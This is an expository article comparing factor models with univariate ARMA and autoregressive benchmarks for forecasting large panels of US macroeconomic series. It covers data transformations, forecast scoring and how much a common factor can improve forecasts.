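# Factor models versus univariate ARMA models for forecasting many macroeconomic series

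## The two kinds of model and how their forecasts are scored

Economic forecasters often need predictions for a hundred or more monthly series at once, such as factory output, employment, housing starts, prices and interest rates. One broad approach is to fit a small model to each series separately, so that the forecast of employment, for example, uses only past employment. The standard tool for this is the autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model. The other approach is to use a factor model. Economic series tend to rise and fall together, so a factor model can condense the whole collection into a few unobserved series, called factors. The forecaster then predicts each series from the factors and its own past.

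Much recent work on the United States uses FRED-MD, a public database at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. McCracken and Ng (2015) described its first version, which had 134 monthly series, most of them going back to January 1959. Of these, 32 cover the labor market and 17 cover output and income; the rest cover housing, orders and inventories, money and credit, interest and exchange rates, prices and the stock market. Before FRED-MD, many researchers assembled such panels from a commercial database whose license forbade redistribution, and two people starting from the same raw data could end up with different series.

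The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page has a new file every month and an archive going back to August 1999. Each file is a vintage, the data as they stood on that date, before later revisions. The panel changes a little as agencies discontinue some series and start others. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) study a pretrained forecasting model and also run the two older methods. They count 112 series in the first vintage and 126 in the December 2024 vintage. They drop 14 that are discontinued, irregular or released late, and forecast 123.

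The task is now to forecast each of about 120 series, from one month to two years ahead. *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (Stock and Watson, 2002) forecasts 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, while Carriero and colleagues forecast at most 12 months ahead.

### Making the series stationary

The US industrial production index has risen several-fold since 1959, so the raw index has no fixed average for forecasts to return to. Forecasters therefore transform each series until it is stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and the correlation between values a given number of months apart stay the same over time.

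A second reason for doing this is that many economic series are integrated of order one, meaning that a shock shifts their level permanently and only their month-to-month changes are stationary. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that regressions among unrelated series of this sort may be spurious. The danger is greater with 120 such series, because a search for common movement would find shared trends first.

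For industrial production the cure is to take logarithms and then differences. Stock and Watson define growth in month t as

y_t = 1200 ln(IP_t / IP_{t−1}),

where the 1200 converts a monthly change into a percentage at an annual rate. If the index goes from 100 to 100.5, y_t is about 6 percent. For a forecast h months ahead their target is

y^h_{t+h} = (1200/h) ln(IP_{t+h} / IP_t),

which is simply the mean of the next h monthly growth rates. This choice affects how one should read results at long horizons. A one-month strike moves that month's growth a great deal and the twelve-month average rather little, so a twelve-month target of this kind can be easier to forecast than its distance suggests.

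Other series need other treatment. These are some of the transformations that McCracken and Ng suggest:

| Series | Transformation | What the model then forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, payroll employment | difference of the logarithm | monthly growth |
| Unemployment rate, federal funds rate | difference | monthly change in percentage points |
| Housing starts | logarithm | the level, in logs |
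| Ten-year Treasury yield minus federal funds rate | none | the spread itself |
| M2 money stock | second difference of the logarithm | change in the growth rate |

The choice of transformation is partly a matter of judgment. Stock and Watson differenced the logarithm of prices twice, which makes the target a change in inflation, although they thought a single difference would also have described the data adequately. In *FRED-QD*, a paper on the quarterly companion database, McCracken and Ng (2020) found that this choice can contribute substantially to forecast accuracy.

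Finally, the forecaster subtracts each series' mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that every series has mean zero and variance one. The resulting value of series i in month t is x_it. There are N series and T months.

### AR and ARMA models

The simplest univariate model is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

x_it = a_i x_{i,t−1} + u_it.

Here a_i is a coefficient between −1 and 1, and u_it is a shock that can't be predicted from the series' past. The forecast for h months ahead is the current value times a_i to the power h, so the coefficient measures persistence, or how slowly a shock dies out. If a_i is 0.8, the three-month forecast keeps about half of today's deviation from the mean, and the twelve-month forecast keeps about 7 percent. If a_i is 0.3, the three-month forecast keeps less than 3 percent and is practically the mean.

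An ARMA(1,1) model adds one term:

x_it = a_i x_{i,t−1} + u_it + θ_i u_{i,t−1}.

The moving-average term adds θ_i times last month's shock to this month's value, where last month's shock is the error in the forecast for last month. Suppose a_i is 0.8, θ_i is −0.5, and the series is now two standard deviations above its mean. If the model had predicted exactly that, the error is zero and the next forecast is 1.6. If the model had predicted only 0.4, the error is 1.6 and the next forecast falls to 0.8. A negative θ_i therefore gives less weight to unexpected movements, which suits a series with substantial measurement error or with disturbances that mostly fade within the month.

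The ARMA(1,1) forecast is also a weighted sum of all past values. The most recent value has a weight of a_i + θ_i, and the weight is multiplied by −θ_i for each month further back, which in the example gives 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on. A pure autoregression would need a separate coefficient for each month, while the ARMA model produces the whole pattern with two coefficients.

The univariate benchmark in these studies is usually a pure autoregression rather than a full ARMA model. Carriero and colleagues use an AR(1), and Stock and Watson use an autoregression with up to six lags.

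### The factor model

A factor model describes all N series together. With one factor,

x_it = λ_i f_t + e_it.

The factor f_t has no subscript i because it is the same for every series. The loading λ_i measures how strongly series i responds to it. If the factor tracks economic activity, payrolls will have a positive loading and unemployment a negative one. The product λ_i f_t is the common component of the series. The remainder, e_it, is the idiosyncratic component, which is specific to series i or shared with only a few others. It can come from a strike at one company, a mild winter that cuts utility output, or sampling error in a survey. With r factors, the common component is the sum of r such products.

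Forecasters cannot observe f_t, but they can estimate it by averaging many series. If 120 series all have a loading of 0.4 on a factor with variance one, the factor accounts for 0.16 of the variance of each series and the idiosyncratic component for 0.84, so any single series is a poor measure of f_t. Averaging the 120 series in each month leaves the common part unchanged, with a variance of 0.16. If the idiosyncratic parts are uncorrelated with one another, they largely cancel, and the variance of their average is 0.84/120, or 0.007. The factor then accounts for 96 percent of the variance of the average. Actual loadings differ in size and sign, so a plain average is unsuitable, and forecasters commonly use principal components, a method that chooses the weights from the data.

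The assumption that idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated is convenient but often unrealistic. Stock and Watson (2016), in *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics*, mention series from the same survey, whose measurement errors may be correlated, and sectors with their own dynamics. The averaging argument still holds with a fair amount of such correlation. If the 120 series fall into blocks of six, with a correlation of 0.5 between the idiosyncratic components inside each block, the variance of the average idiosyncratic part rises to 0.0245, and the factor still accounts for 87 percent of the variance of the average across series. Econometricians call a model that allows this limited correlation an approximate factor model, and one that rules it out an exact factor model.

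The difference bears directly on forecasting. In the exact model with normally distributed shocks, Stock and Watson's chapter shows, the best forecast of a series needs only the factors and the series' own past. The other 119 series have nothing to add once the factors are known. In the approximate model a closely related series or two may still help. Leaving those aside, the forecasting equation is short:

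x_{i,t+h} = b_i f_t + c_i x_it + error,

an autoregression with the factor added, and with more lags or more factors if the data support them.

The alternative is a vector autoregression, which puts every series into every equation. Chen and Wang give its number of coefficients as the square of the number of series times the number of lags. With 120 series and one lag, that is 14,400 coefficients, or 120 in each equation. McCracken and Ng's panel, for example, had 658 months of data from which to estimate them. The one-factor equations above have 240 slopes in total, plus 120 loadings.

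In 1946, Burns and Mitchell described the business cycle as expansions and contractions that occur at about the same time in many economic activities, a definition that Doz and Fuleky quote in their account of dynamic factor models. Burns and Mitchell also used diffusion indexes, which score each series in a group 100 if it rose, 50 if it was unchanged and 0 if it fell. For univariate models, Carriero and colleagues credit Box and Jenkins (1976) with establishing that low-order autoregressive and moving-average models capture a large share of the forecastable variation in single economic series. *High-Dimensional Dynamic Factor Models* (2022) dates factor analysis of independent observations to Spearman in 1904, and its extension to time series to Geweke and to Sargent and Sims in 1977. Sargent and Sims's paper, *Business Cycle Modeling Without Pretending to Have Too Much A Priori Economic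 Theory*, modeled the common cycle formally. Most early applications used few series. Around 2000, Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Reichlin developed estimators for large panels in which series may respond to the factors with a delay. *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002), by Stock and Watson, proved that forecasts from estimated factors converge on those from the true factors as N and T both grow.

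### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. The mean squared forecast error, or MSE, is the average of the squared errors over all the months in the test. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the series. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 4 adds as much to the MSE as sixteen errors of 1.

Some series are far more volatile than others, so researchers usually report the relative MSE, which is a model's MSE divided by that of the univariate benchmark. A value below 1 means the model forecasts better than the benchmark. For example, if an autoregression's errors over three months are 2, −1 and 3, and a factor model's are 1, −2 and 2, the MSEs are 4.67 and 3.00. The relative MSE is 0.64, even though the factor model did worse in the second month.

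Some studies instead report the ratio of RMSEs, which is easy to mistake for the ratio of MSEs. In the example just given, the RMSE ratio is 0.80, which makes the gain look much smaller even though the forecasts are the same. Stock and Watson report MSE ratios. Carriero and colleagues report RMSE ratios, with a median of 0.979 for their factor model at the one-month horizon. Squaring that gives a relative MSE of about 0.958, so the reduction is 4.2 percent in MSE, compared with 2.1 percent in RMSE. In general, a small percentage reduction in RMSE is roughly doubled when measured in MSE. Squaring works for the median over 123 series because it keeps the ratios in the same order, but it does not work for a mean of ratios.

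In-sample R-squared measures how well a model fits the data used to estimate it. It equals one minus the sum of squared residuals divided by the sum of squared deviations of the series from its mean, which is the share of the variance that the model explains. McCracken and Ng regressed each of their 134 series on the factors and found an average R-squared of 0.159 for the first factor and 0.476 for eight together. The fit varies widely across series. The first factor alone explains 0.632 of the variance of industrial production growth, but in 22 series all eight leave about 90 percent of the variance unexplained. Broad aggregates over longer spans fit better still. In Stock and Watson's chapter, one factor from 58 quarterly series on real activity gives an R-squared of 0.73 for four-quarter GDP growth and 0.92 for employment growth.

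R-squared values this high can mislead a forecaster. They measure how well a factor explains a series in the same period, but a forecaster has to predict later values from today's factor. A factor that explains 63 percent of the variance in this month's industrial production may explain much less of next month's. R-squared also cannot fall when a variable is added to a least-squares regression, even if the variable is pure noise. The MSE on new data can rise, and it usually does when the added factor is useless, because the factor's true coefficient is zero and the estimate is almost never exactly zero.

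Adding a factor to the equation for one series brings in information from the other 119, but it also adds at least one more coefficient to estimate from a few hundred months of data. The factor improves the forecast if that information lowers the MSE by more than the estimation error raises it. There is no reason to expect the same result for payrolls as for consumer prices, or for next month as for next year.

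## How much a factor can add to a series' own history

Estimation error complicates any comparison between the two methods, so it helps to start with a forecaster who knows every coefficient and observes the factor itself. The gain from the factor in this case is roughly an upper limit on the gain in practice, because a real forecaster has to estimate both the coefficients and the factor from data, which adds error. This limit depends on R-squared, but just as much on how persistent the factor and the rest of the series are, how quickly the series responds to the factor, and what the forecaster is trying to predict.

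### The ARMA model that a factor implies

Take one series and drop the subscript i, so that x_t = λf_t + e_t. Let the factor follow a first-order autoregression,

f_t = φf_{t−1} + η_t,

where η_t is the factor's own shock, with variance σ_η². Let the idiosyncratic component e_t be white noise, meaning that its values in different months are uncorrelated, with variance σ_e². Subtracting φ times last month's value of the series from this month's removes the factor and leaves only shocks:

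x_t − φx_{t−1} = λη_t + e_t − φe_{t−1}.

The right-hand side is correlated with its own value one month earlier, because e_{t−1} appears in both, but not with any earlier value. That is the defining property of a first-order moving average. The series therefore follows an ARMA(1,1) model,

x_t = φx_{t−1} + v_t − θv_{t−1},

as Peña and Poncela showed in *Forecasting with Nonstationary Dynamic Factor Models* (2000). The minus sign makes θ positive whenever φ is positive, so a moving-average coefficient of −0.5 in the earlier notation is a θ of 0.5 here. The shock v_t is the one-month forecast error of someone who sees only this series.

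If the factor model is true, the univariate ARMA(1,1) is also correctly specified, and it gives the best linear forecast from the series' own past. Its only disadvantage is that it uses less information than the factor model.

To find θ, equate the variance and the first autocovariance of the two expressions for x_t − φx_{t−1}:

λ²σ_η² + (1 + φ²)σ_e² = (1 + θ²)σ_v²

φσ_e² = θσ_v².

The second equation gives σ_v² = φσ_e²/θ. Putting this into the first produces a quadratic in θ, and the root below one is

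θ = [b − √(b² − 4φ²)] / (2φ), with b = 1 + φ² + λ²σ_η²/σ_e².

If the factor's shocks are large relative to the noise, θ is close to zero and the series is nearly a pure autoregression. If the loading is zero, θ equals φ, the autoregressive and moving-average terms cancel, and the series is white noise.

A series follows exactly the ARMA model in the earlier example, with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 and a θ of 0.5 in the present notation, if half its variance comes from a factor with a persistence of 0.8 and the other half is white noise.

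### The gain from knowing the factor

A forecaster who observes the factor predicts the series h months ahead as φ^h λf_t. A univariate forecaster uses the same formula but has to estimate the common component, λf_t, from the series' past. Neither can foresee the shocks of the next h months, so these shocks add equally to both MSEs. The univariate forecaster's MSE is therefore higher by φ^(2h) times the variance of the error in estimating λf_t.

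That variance is (φ − θ)σ_e²/φ, so the factor lowers the MSE by

φ^(2h−1) (φ − θ)σ_e².

The one-month-ahead formula follows from the two equations above. The univariate MSE is φσ_e²/θ, the MSE with the factor known is λ²σ_η² + σ_e², and the difference simplifies to φ(φ − θ)σ_e². Niang, Legros and Pichery (2015), in *On factor-augmented univariate forecasting*, proved the formula for every horizon. The gain is positive whenever the loading and φ are both nonzero, and with each further month it shrinks to φ² times its previous size.

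Now set λ, the variance of the factor and the variance of the noise all to one. The series has a variance of 2, and the factor's R-squared is 0.5. Since the factor has unit variance, σ_η² is 1 − φ², and the formulas reduce to

MSE with the factor known: 2 − φ²

MSE of the ARMA forecast: 1 + √(1 − φ²).

The relative MSE is the first divided by the second. The last column repeats the calculation for a series with an R-squared of 0.1.

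| φ | θ | MSE, factor known | MSE, ARMA | Relative MSE, R-squared 0.5 | Relative MSE, R-squared 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.75 | 1.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

(The θ and MSE columns refer to the series with an R-squared of 0.5.)

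Even perfect knowledge of a factor that explains half the variance cuts the one-month MSE by at most 17 percent. This gain peaks at a φ of about 0.91. When φ is zero, knowing this month's factor doesn't help forecast next month's value. As φ rises, this month's factor helps more in predicting next month's. But a persistent factor also changes slowly, so the univariate forecaster can estimate it from the series itself by averaging away the noise over many past months. The variance of the univariate forecaster's error about the current factor is 0.46 when φ is 0.5, 0.30 when φ is 0.9, and 0.12 when φ is 0.99.

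The example with the lower R-squared is closer to the typical US series, since the average R-squared of the first factor in McCracken and Ng's panel is 0.159. In this example, the factor lowers the MSE by at most 6 percent relative to the ARMA forecast. With φ at 0.9, the factor forecast removes 8.1 percent of the series' variance, more than three times the 2.5 percent that the ARMA forecast removes. But neither forecast can predict the remaining 92 percent, which makes up most of both MSEs.

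A higher R-squared doesn't always mean a larger gain. With φ at 0.5, raising the R-squared from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the relative MSE from 0.94 back up to 0.97, because the series then consists almost entirely of the factor and its own history already contains most of the same information.

### How many series it takes

Peña and Poncela also derived the gain when the forecaster knows the coefficients but must estimate the factor from m series. The best estimate combines last month's forecast of the factor with a weighted average of this month's series, each divided by its loading. The weight on a series is its squared loading divided by its noise variance, so series with larger loadings and less noise count more.

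In the example with an R-squared of 0.5 and a φ of 0.9, the relative MSE is 0.91 with four such series, 0.87 with ten, and 0.833 with 120, compared with 0.829 when the factor is known. If every series has an R-squared of only 0.1, the relative MSE is 0.98 with four series and 0.947 with 120, compared with a limit of 0.942. A large panel matters most when each series is a poor measure of the factor on its own.

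In Peña and Poncela's illustration, the factor follows a random walk (φ = 1) and all loadings and shock variances equal one. They put the reduction in one-month MSE at 6 percent with four series and 14 percent as the number of series grows without limit. Both figures are too low because the printed calculation has √3 where the formula requires √5. The correct values are 16 and 24 percent.

Their simulations support the higher figures. They generated four series from this model 1,000 times, estimated each model on 104 observations and forecast the next 20. One period ahead, the RMSE was 1.657 for a univariate autoregression in differences and 1.534 for the factor model, a 14 percent reduction in MSE. When they made the factor's influence on the series much stronger, the reduction fell to 4 percent, as one would expect if each series already reveals most of the factor.

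The random-walk case also shows that a gain can persist yet become unimportant. With φ equal to one, the gain formula becomes (1 − θ)σ_e², which does not depend on the horizon. In the simulations, the factor model's MSE was lower than the univariate model's by 0.39 one period ahead and by 0.34 twenty periods ahead. But the univariate MSE rose from 2.7 to 20.7 over the same span, because the shocks to a random walk accumulate, so the reduction fell from 14 percent to less than 2. Peña and Poncela regard the persistent gain as contradicting Christoffersen and Diebold, who found in 1998 that modeling common trends does not improve long-horizon forecasts, but the two results are similar when the gain is measured as a ratio.

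### When the rest of the series is persistent too

White noise is a convenient assumption for the idiosyncratic component, but often a poor one. A sector with troubles of its own may stay depressed for a year while the rest of the economy grows. Let e_t therefore follow its own autoregression, e_t = ρe_{t−1} + ν_t, where ν_t is a new shock. The forecast for next month is now

ρx_t + λ(φ − ρ)f_t.

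The coefficient on the factor is proportional to the difference between the two persistences. If φ and ρ are equal, the factor drops out of the equation. The series is then an exact AR(1), so the forecaster needs only its current value, and the gain is zero whether the factor explains 5 or 95 percent of the variance.

Dufour and Stevanović's *Factor Models and VARMA Processes* (2009), crediting Boivin and Ng's *Understanding and Comparing Factor-Based Forecasts* (2005), states that a factor adds to a series' own history if the series loads on it and the series' common and idiosyncratic components have different dynamics. It also allows both components to have moving-average terms, in which case equal autoregressive coefficients don't make the factor redundant unless the moving-average coefficients are equal too.

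A factor can add to a series' own history when the series' current value combines two components that fade at different speeds. Suppose payroll growth is well above its mean. If the factor caused the excess and its autoregressive coefficient φ is 0.9, most of the excess will remain next month. If a one-month disturbance caused it, none will remain. The forecaster can use the factor to estimate how much of the excess comes from each component. When both fade at the same rate, this division doesn't affect the forecast.

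With an R-squared of 0.5 and a φ of 0.9, the one-month results are as follows.

| Persistence of the idiosyncratic component, ρ | Coefficient on the factor | Relative MSE |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 |

Moderate idiosyncratic persistence removes most of the gain from the factor. At a ρ of 0.5, the factor still explains half the variance but reduces the MSE by only 6 percent. Negative persistence, in which a high month tends to precede a low one, increases the gain because it makes the factor and idiosyncratic components easier to distinguish in principle, and confusing them hurts the forecast more.

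The first factor explains 63 percent of the variance in industrial production growth, but the gain from adding it to the series' own history also depends on how persistent the unexplained 37 percent is.

A regression of next month's value on today's value and today's factor estimates both coefficients in the equation directly, so the forecaster doesn't need to know φ and ρ separately. Boivin and Ng found that forecasting this way gave smaller errors than forecasting the common and idiosyncratic components separately when the dynamics were unknown and as complex as those of actual data. No method was systematically better when the dynamics were simple and known.

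### Series that respond late

So far we have assumed that each series responds to the factor in the same month, but many probably respond later. A firm that loses orders may cut overtime first and staff some months later. Suppose a series responds one month late, so that x_t = λf_{t−1} + e_t. Next month's common component is then λf_t, which the forecaster already knows.

Shifting the factor by a month leaves the correlations within the series unchanged, so the ARMA model and its MSE stay the same. But the MSE with the factor known falls from 2 − φ² to 1, the variance of the noise alone. With an R-squared of 0.5 and a φ of 0.9, the relative MSE drops from 0.83 to 0.70.

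The change is greatest for a white-noise factor, which does nothing for a series that responds at once but halves the one-month MSE for one that responds a month late. The late series' own history is white noise and can't help predict it, but the current factor accounts for half the variance of next month's value. The factor gives no advantage two months ahead. When the series instead moves a month before the factor, the relative MSE is 0.92 with a φ of 0.9. The factor still helps because last month's movement in the series was noisy, and today's factor helps show how much of it was noise.

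Factor models can accommodate these delays by giving each series several loadings, one for each lag of the factor. The survey *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models* (2024) presents such a model, in which the number of lags can differ between series. Dufour and Stevanović explain that these models are usually estimated by treating the factor and its lags as separate factors that affect the series without delay, so a single factor with two lags becomes three factors.

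Mitchell, Robertson and Wright (2018), in *R2 bounds for predictive models*, derived a limit on how much a multivariate model could gain over a univariate one if the timing were ideal. Calculating it requires only the univariate ARMA coefficients. They were trying to explain why many kinds of multivariate models have struggled to beat univariate ones consistently. If a series follows an ARMA(1,1) with moving-average coefficient θ and has a single underlying predictor, the relative one-month MSE cannot fall below θ². With more predictors, the limit is the product of the squares of all the moving-average coefficients.

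For a θ of 0.63, the value in the example, the limit is 0.39, which in theory leaves ample room for improvement. For a θ of 0.95, the limit is 0.90, so no predictor of this type can improve on the univariate forecast by more than about a tenth. A forecaster can therefore fit an ARMA model to each series before extracting any factors, and see where a factor has little chance of helping.

However, the limit is only as reliable as the ARMA model it is derived from. Mitchell and colleagues applied two established univariate models to quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2017. Both implied that past inflation was nearly useless for predicting changes in inflation in the mid-1970s. But one model allowed for an almost perfect predictor in those years, while the other implied that a predictor could add almost nothing. The models differ in whether temporary movements in inflation can persist, and their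 univariate forecasts perform too similarly to show which is right. A system with more than one predictor can also exceed the single-predictor limit, but only if its forecasts are less persistent than those of a single AR(1) predictor would be.

### A single month or an average

All these figures refer to the value of the series in a single month. For growth rates, Stock and Watson instead forecast the average over the next h months. The choice of target matters little at short horizons but a great deal at long ones.

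Knowing the factor barely improves a forecast of the value twelve months ahead when φ is 0.9, the R-squared is 0.5 and the idiosyncratic components are white noise. Today's factor explains only 0.9^24, or 8 percent, of the variance of the factor a year from now. The MSE is 1.92 with the factor known and 1.94 with only the series' own history, a ratio of 0.99.

For the average of the next twelve months, the MSEs are 0.48 and 0.57, and the ratio is 0.85. Two things have changed. The average includes the next few months, which today's factor helps predict, and the twelve idiosyncratic components largely cancel. Averaging reduces the idiosyncratic variance from 1 to 0.083, while the factor's persistence keeps the variance of its twelve-month average at 0.69.

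| Horizon h, in months | Value in month h, R-squared 0.5 | Average of months 1 to h, R-squared 0.5 | Average of months 1 to h, R-squared 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The gain declines steadily with the horizon when the forecast is for a single month, but grows at first when it is for an average, reaching 26 percent at three months for the series with the higher R-squared. The last column is perhaps the most useful in practice. For a series with a monthly R-squared of 0.1, the gain is 6 percent one month ahead but 15 percent for the twelve-month average, because averaging removes most of the noise that obscures the factor. The factor accounts for 48 percent of the variance of the twelve-month average.

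Two studies can report very different gains at "twelve months" from the same data and the same factors if one forecasts the average over the twelve months and the other forecasts the twelfth month alone. The larger gain for averages depends on the idiosyncratic component being short-lived. If it is as persistent as the factor, averaging reduces both equally, and the gain is zero for both targets.

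### Simulations and European output

Niang and colleagues tested their formula on simulated panels of 10, 20 and 50 series over about 100 periods. They estimated the coefficients and used principal components to extract the common and idiosyncratic components. They then added each series' estimated idiosyncratic component, instead of the factor, to its univariate equation. With one factor, this is equivalent to adding the factor, because subtracting the idiosyncratic component from the series leaves the common component.

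With 50 series and a φ of 0.8, the average one-period RMSE was 1.516 for an AR(1), 1.475 for an ARMA(1,1) and 1.410 with the idiosyncratic component added. The MSE in the last case was about 9 percent lower than the ARMA model's. With a φ of 0.2, the three RMSEs were within 1 percent of one another, and the ARMA model did slightly worse than the AR(1), presumably because the error from estimating its extra coefficient outweighed the benefit of including it.

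The formula implies a gain at a unit root (φ = 1), but with ten series the method's RMSE was 3.16, against 1.54 for the ARMA model, which makes its MSE about four times as large. The results were no better with 20 or 50 series. Niang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating factors from integrated series.

The design of the simulation probably contributed. Each series had a randomly drawn intercept, which produces a linear trend when φ equals one. The fifty series then have a second common component, a linear time trend with a different slope in each series, and over 100 periods it can easily outweigh the factor. A procedure that extracts one component may well pick up the trend and leave the factor in the residual.

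Peña and Poncela's factor model, by contrast, still beat the univariate forecasts at a unit root. They built the random walk into the model and estimated it by maximum likelihood, and their series had no separate trends. The failure therefore seems to come from how the factor was extracted rather than from the gain formula, which is a good reason to make the series stationary before extracting the factor.

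Peña and Poncela also tried their model on annual real gross national product for Belgium, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They used one common trend, one stationary common factor and a separate autoregression for what remained in each country. They first estimated the model on data for 1949 to 1980 and forecast one year ahead, then added a year of data and re-estimated, repeating these steps to 1997. They compared the forecasts with those from an autoregression of each country's growth rate on its last three values.

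| Country | RMSE, factor model | RMSE, autoregression | Relative MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.27 | 1.92 | 0.44 |
| France | 1.52 | 1.64 | 0.86 |
| Spain | 1.20 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| Netherlands | 1.96 | 2.22 | 0.78 |
| Italy | 1.48 | 1.77 | 0.70 |

The factor model forecast more accurately in all five countries, with a mean RMSE of 1.49 against 1.82. These gains are larger than most in the theoretical examples, but they are based on only 17 forecasts per country. The five countries also shared the same recessions, so their results are not independent.

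Peña and Poncela then removed one country at a time. The factor model's mean RMSE was 1.56 with both four and three countries, still below the autoregression's. With only Belgium and France, it was 2.18, against 1.78 for the autoregression. Their text describes the factor model as the best throughout, which the two-country result contradicts. France's forecasts worsened most, with the RMSE rising from 1.51 to 2.55 when Spain was removed. Two series are too few to separate common movements from those specific to each country, particularly when the model has two factors.

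### The whole panel as one system

Each series in a factor model has its own ARMA form, and together the series follow a VARMA model, which is a vector autoregression that also includes the past forecast errors of all the series. Dufour and Stevanović proved that if the factors follow a vector autoregression with p lags and the idiosyncratic components are white noise, the observed series follow a VARMA model with p autoregressive and p moving-average lags. If the factors also have q moving-average lags, the series still have p autoregressive lags, but their number of moving-average lags is the larger of p and q.

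The proof is mostly substitution. With one factor and one lag, last month's factor equals a weighted average of last month's series, minus the same weighted average of their idiosyncratic components. Put this into the equation for the factor, and then put the factor into the equations for the series. If all N loadings equal one, the result for series i is

x_it = φx̄_{t−1} + η_t + e_it − φē_{t−1},

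where the bars denote averages over the N series. Each series depends on last month's average of the whole panel. With 120 series and a φ of 0.9, the coefficient on each individual series is only 0.0075. The last term corrects for the noise that remains in the average, and it is what makes the system a VARMA.

A vector autoregression with a finite number of lags therefore cannot represent the panel exactly. The moving-average part disappears only if the factor has no dynamics or the series do not load on it, and then the autoregressive part disappears too. Conversely, *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models* notes that if the observed series follow a finite vector autoregression, the factors computed from them generally follow a VARMA.

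Bhamidi, Patel and Pipiras (2023), in *Dynamic factor and VARMA models*, call the equivalence folklore in the field and prove that the moving-average part exists in the required form. They also found that its coefficients are highly restricted. With one factor and 120 series, the moving-average matrix has 14,400 entries, but once the noise variances are standardized, each entry is the product of two loadings and one number shared by all the entries. The moving-average part also shrinks as the number of series grows, because a larger panel averages away more of the noise.

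Peña and Poncela showed that with known coefficients, the one-factor model and its VARMA form produce forecasts with the same MSE. The factor model therefore contains no information that the VARMA form lacks, and its advantage is that it requires far fewer coefficients. This helped even in their random-walk simulation with four series, where the one-period RMSE was 1.534 for the factor model, 1.599 for a vector autoregression in levels, and 1.660 for one in differences. The vector autoregression in differences was no better than forecasting each series separately.

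For a single series, the theorem implies that the proper univariate benchmark is an ARMA model. Dufour and Stevanović point out that the autoregressions commonly used instead are only approximations, and a crude approximation exaggerates the factor's benefit. In the example with an R-squared of 0.5, a φ of 0.9 and white-noise idiosyncratic components, the best AR(1) has a coefficient of 0.45 and a one-month MSE of 1.60, compared with 1.44 for the ARMA model. The factor reduces the MSE by 25 percent relative to the AR(1) but by only 17 percent relative to the ARMA model.

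## Fitting the univariate model that the factors must beat

The univariate model needs to be fitted carefully, because a crude benchmark exaggerates how much the factor helps. With 120 series, the forecaster also has to automate the fitting.

### One series, step by step

In the earlier example, a factor with a persistence of 0.9 accounts for half of the series' variance, and white noise accounts for the other half. The forecaster has 480 months of data and knows nothing about the factor.

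The first step is to make the series stationary and standardize it, and the second is to choose the orders, which are the numbers of autoregressive and moving-average terms. The main guide is the autocorrelations, which are the correlations between values one month apart, two months apart and so on. Here the first four are 0.45, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.33, whereas an AR(1) with the same first autocorrelation would have 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04. A low start followed by a slow decline suggests an ARMA(1,1).

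The third step is estimation. An autoregression needs only least squares, which gives a single answer from a formula. An ARMA model needs a search, because nobody observes the past shocks. For a trial pair of φ and θ, the computer goes through the months in order, calculates each shock as

v_t = x_t − φx_{t−1} + θv_{t−1},

and adds up the squares. It then tries other pairs until the sum stops falling.

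The fourth step is to check that the residuals are uncorrelated. With 480 months of data, each sample autocorrelation of pure noise falls within about 0.09 of zero 95 percent of the time. An AR(1) would leave residual autocorrelations of about −0.11, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.12, all outside that range, which is a fairly clear sign that the model is too small.

Finally, the forecaster computes next month's forecast as φx_t − θv_t and multiplies by φ again for each further month. The forecaster then reverses the standardization and, if the target is a level, adds up the predicted changes.

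Re-estimating models for 120 series every month over a 20-year test takes 28,800 fits, too many to inspect individually, so the forecaster needs fixed rules. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, used such rules on 170 monthly US series. They took logarithms and differences according to the type of series, and dropped observations that exceeded the median by more than six times the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. For some of their models, they used an information criterion to select a lag order from 0 to 12 each month. An information criterion adds a penalty for each coefficient to a measure of poor fit, and the forecaster picks the lag order with the lowest total. The two usual criteria are the AIC and the BIC, and the BIC has the heavier penalty.

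Automatic models occasionally produce absurd forecasts that a person would catch. Stock and Watson trimmed such forecasts in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*. If a model predicted a larger change than the series had ever shown, they substituted a forecast of no change.

### How much the choice of benchmark matters

The table gives the one-month MSE of several benchmarks for the example series, assuming known coefficients. With the factor known, the MSE is 1.19.

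| Benchmark | One-month MSE | Apparent gain from the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's value | 2.200 | 46% |
| The mean | 2.000 | 41% |
| AR(1) | 1.595 | 25% |
| AR(2) | 1.492 | 20% |
| AR(4) | 1.444 | 18% |
| ARMA(1,1) | 1.436 | 17% |

The factor forecast is the same in every row. About a third of its apparent gain over the AR(1) comes from lags that the AR(1) omits.

The first two rows are both random-walk forecasts, and authors don't always say which they mean. If the series is the growth of industrial production, the first row is a random walk in growth, which predicts that next month's growth will equal this month's. The second row is a random walk with drift in the index itself, which predicts average growth every month. A third version predicts no change in the index and does badly for any series with a trend.

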